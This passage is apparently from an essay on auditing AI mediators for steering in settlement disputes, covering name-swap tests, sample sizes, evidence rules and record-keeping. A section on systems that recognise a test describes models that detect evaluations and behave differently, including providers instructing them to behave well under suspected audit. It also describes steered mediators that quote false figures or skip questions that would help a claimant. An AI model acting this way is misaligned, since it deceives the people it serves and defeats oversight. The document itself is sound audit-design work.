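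Researchers have long tested for discrimination by sending employers identical job applications under different names. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) applies the idea to AI systems that assess emergency patients, changing the patient's gender and name but not the symptoms. It also measures how much the answers vary when the input stays the same, because they can differ even on a model's most predictable setting.

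The more the settlements vary, the more runs the tester needs. For each version, the number is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / d)²,

where s is the standard deviation of the settlements, which measures their spread, and d is the difference the tester wants to detect. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (5% significance). The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a difference of size d if it exists (80% power). If settlements have a standard deviation of $10,000 and the tester wants to detect a tilt of $2,000, the calculation is

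2 × 7.84 × 5² = 392 runs per version,

or 784 in total. Detecting a $1,000 difference would take four times as many.

Here the tilt is the difference in price between the two versions. If the mediator moves the price by $1,000 in favour of whichever side has the tie, switching the tie from one side to the other changes the price by $2,000. Comparing a mediator that has a tie to Delta with one that has no tie would show a difference of only $1,000.

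The tester should use the provider's real instructions and swap only the parties' names. Shoppers got one product 40% of the time whether or not Li told the shopping assistant that the platform would benefit from it. The rate rose to 70% when Li told the assistant to avoid asking about the rival's strength. A swap test that only named Delta as a client could therefore miss a bias that the real instructions produce.

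Small errors in an audit's design can also change its result. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing applicants' names to signal race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference. Being listed first affected a candidate's ranking about as much as any demographic difference they measured, and possibly more. One apparent racial difference disappeared once each group had the same applications.

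Vohra and Ravikiran also planted known biases in some of the data to see whether their method would find them. The method recovered the larger biases well but was unreliable for the smallest. Anyone auditing a mediator could do the same by telling it to favour Delta by $2,000 and checking that the test detects the bias. A provider that passes should have to publish the smallest bias the test could have detected.

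### What swapping the tie cannot show

Suppose a swap test finds that a tie to Delta lowers the average settlement from $60,000 to $58,000. Every claimant may have lost $2,000, or one in ten may have lost $20,000 and the rest nothing. The average is the same in both cases, so it does not show how much, if anything, Mara lost. The claimants in the test are also simulated, and may be easier or harder to persuade than she is.

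Even if everyone lost the same amount, the test would be weak evidence that the tilt caused a settlement as low as Mara's. If settlements follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10,000, about 11.5% would be $48,000 or less without the tie, compared with 15.9% with it. Nearly three-quarters of the people who settled that low with the tie would therefore have done so anyway. Mara would need evidence from her own conversation, such as the false 40% figure.

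The test would miss the mediator that learned in training to favour quick settlements, because that preference does not depend on the tie. The mediator would be equally biased in both versions, so the gap would be zero. *DRAssist* (2025) gives a real example of this kind of bias, in which every model tested on internet domain name disputes leaned towards the complainant. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) found that signs of authority influenced AI decisions more than demographic details did (5.8% compared with 2.2%). A test that swapped only demographics would have missed the influence of authority.

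A tester could check an AI mediator for a preference for speed by making the claimant impatient in half the runs and the company impatient in the other half. Because impatient people often get worse deals from honest bargaining too, the tester would also need to run the same disputes with a human mediator, or with none, to see how much the AI mediator added to the impatient party's loss.

### Systems that recognise a test

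Test results are useful only if the system behaves the same way with real people as it does in tests. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models recognise tests when asked, using 746 transcripts. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study did not measure whether models act on this recognition, and *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research in which recognising a test had little effect on behaviour. So a model that can recognise an audit is not necessarily cheating, but a dishonest provider could instruct it to behave well whenever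 it suspects one.

Testers cannot rely on a model to say when it suspects a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often, in safety tests and in ordinary use, a model remarks that it is being tested, but cautions that a model may recognize a test without saying so.

Models can easily spot some swap tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran put identical applications with different names side by side and later asked the models what the request was for, 89% of the answers called it a fairness or bias test. When they hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, only 2% did. A tester should therefore send disputes one at a time, with varied details, from accounts the provider cannot identify. This seems achievable, since *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) describes test scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use.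 The provider's actual settlements are another useful check, although companies with ties to the provider may differ from others in ways that also affect the price.

### Privacy and the burden of proof

An audit of real disputes may require reading what people told a mediator about their debts and fears, which mediation confidentiality may prevent. Investigators can do much of the checking without private conversations, starting with the provider's contracts, its instructions and a swap test. They should open Mara's chat only with her consent or a court order. An independent examiner could read Delta's private chat with the mediator and report only what is relevant to the steering. Providers have a fair reason to hide their instructions from parties who might exploit them, but not from an auditor bound to secrecy.

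Mara should have to present some evidence before the provider has to defend itself. It would be reasonable to require evidence that she relied on the system and one concrete sign of wrongdoing, such as an undisclosed payment, a failed swap test or missing records. The provider should then have to produce the instructions, the model version and its test results, because it holds the evidence and can more easily afford to run tests. If each replay cost $2, all 784 would cost $1,568, which is little for a company but a lot for a claimant who may have lost $2,000.

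A single failed test should not decide the case. Suppose 10 of 100 mediators have a $2,000 tilt. The test will catch about eight of them but also flag four or five of the 90 without a tilt, so more than a third of the mediators that fail will have been wrongly flagged. Repeating the test with new runs would clear nearly all of those. Providers should also have to commit to a test before running it, as Vohra and Ravikiran did with their main comparison, so that they cannot run ten tests and publish only the best result.

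Missing records are stronger evidence of steering when honest providers rarely lose them. Suppose AI intermediaries have steered 10% of claimants, and the records are missing in 60% of those cases and 20% of the others. A claimant whose records are missing then has a 25% chance of having been steered. If a legal duty to keep records cut the 20% to 2% and left the 60% unchanged, that chance would rise to 77%. The law should therefore first require providers to keep records for at least as long as a party could still challenge the settlement, and only then presume steering when records are missing. An honest provider could avoid this presumption by keeping its records, whereas Faraoni's would apply to any company with a common kind of privacy policy.

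The presumption should apply only to those responsible for the records. Missing records should count against the provider when Mara claims damages from it, but against Delta only if Delta ran the system, or knew or had reason to know of the tie. Otherwise an innocent company could lose its settlement because a mediator's provider deleted a file.
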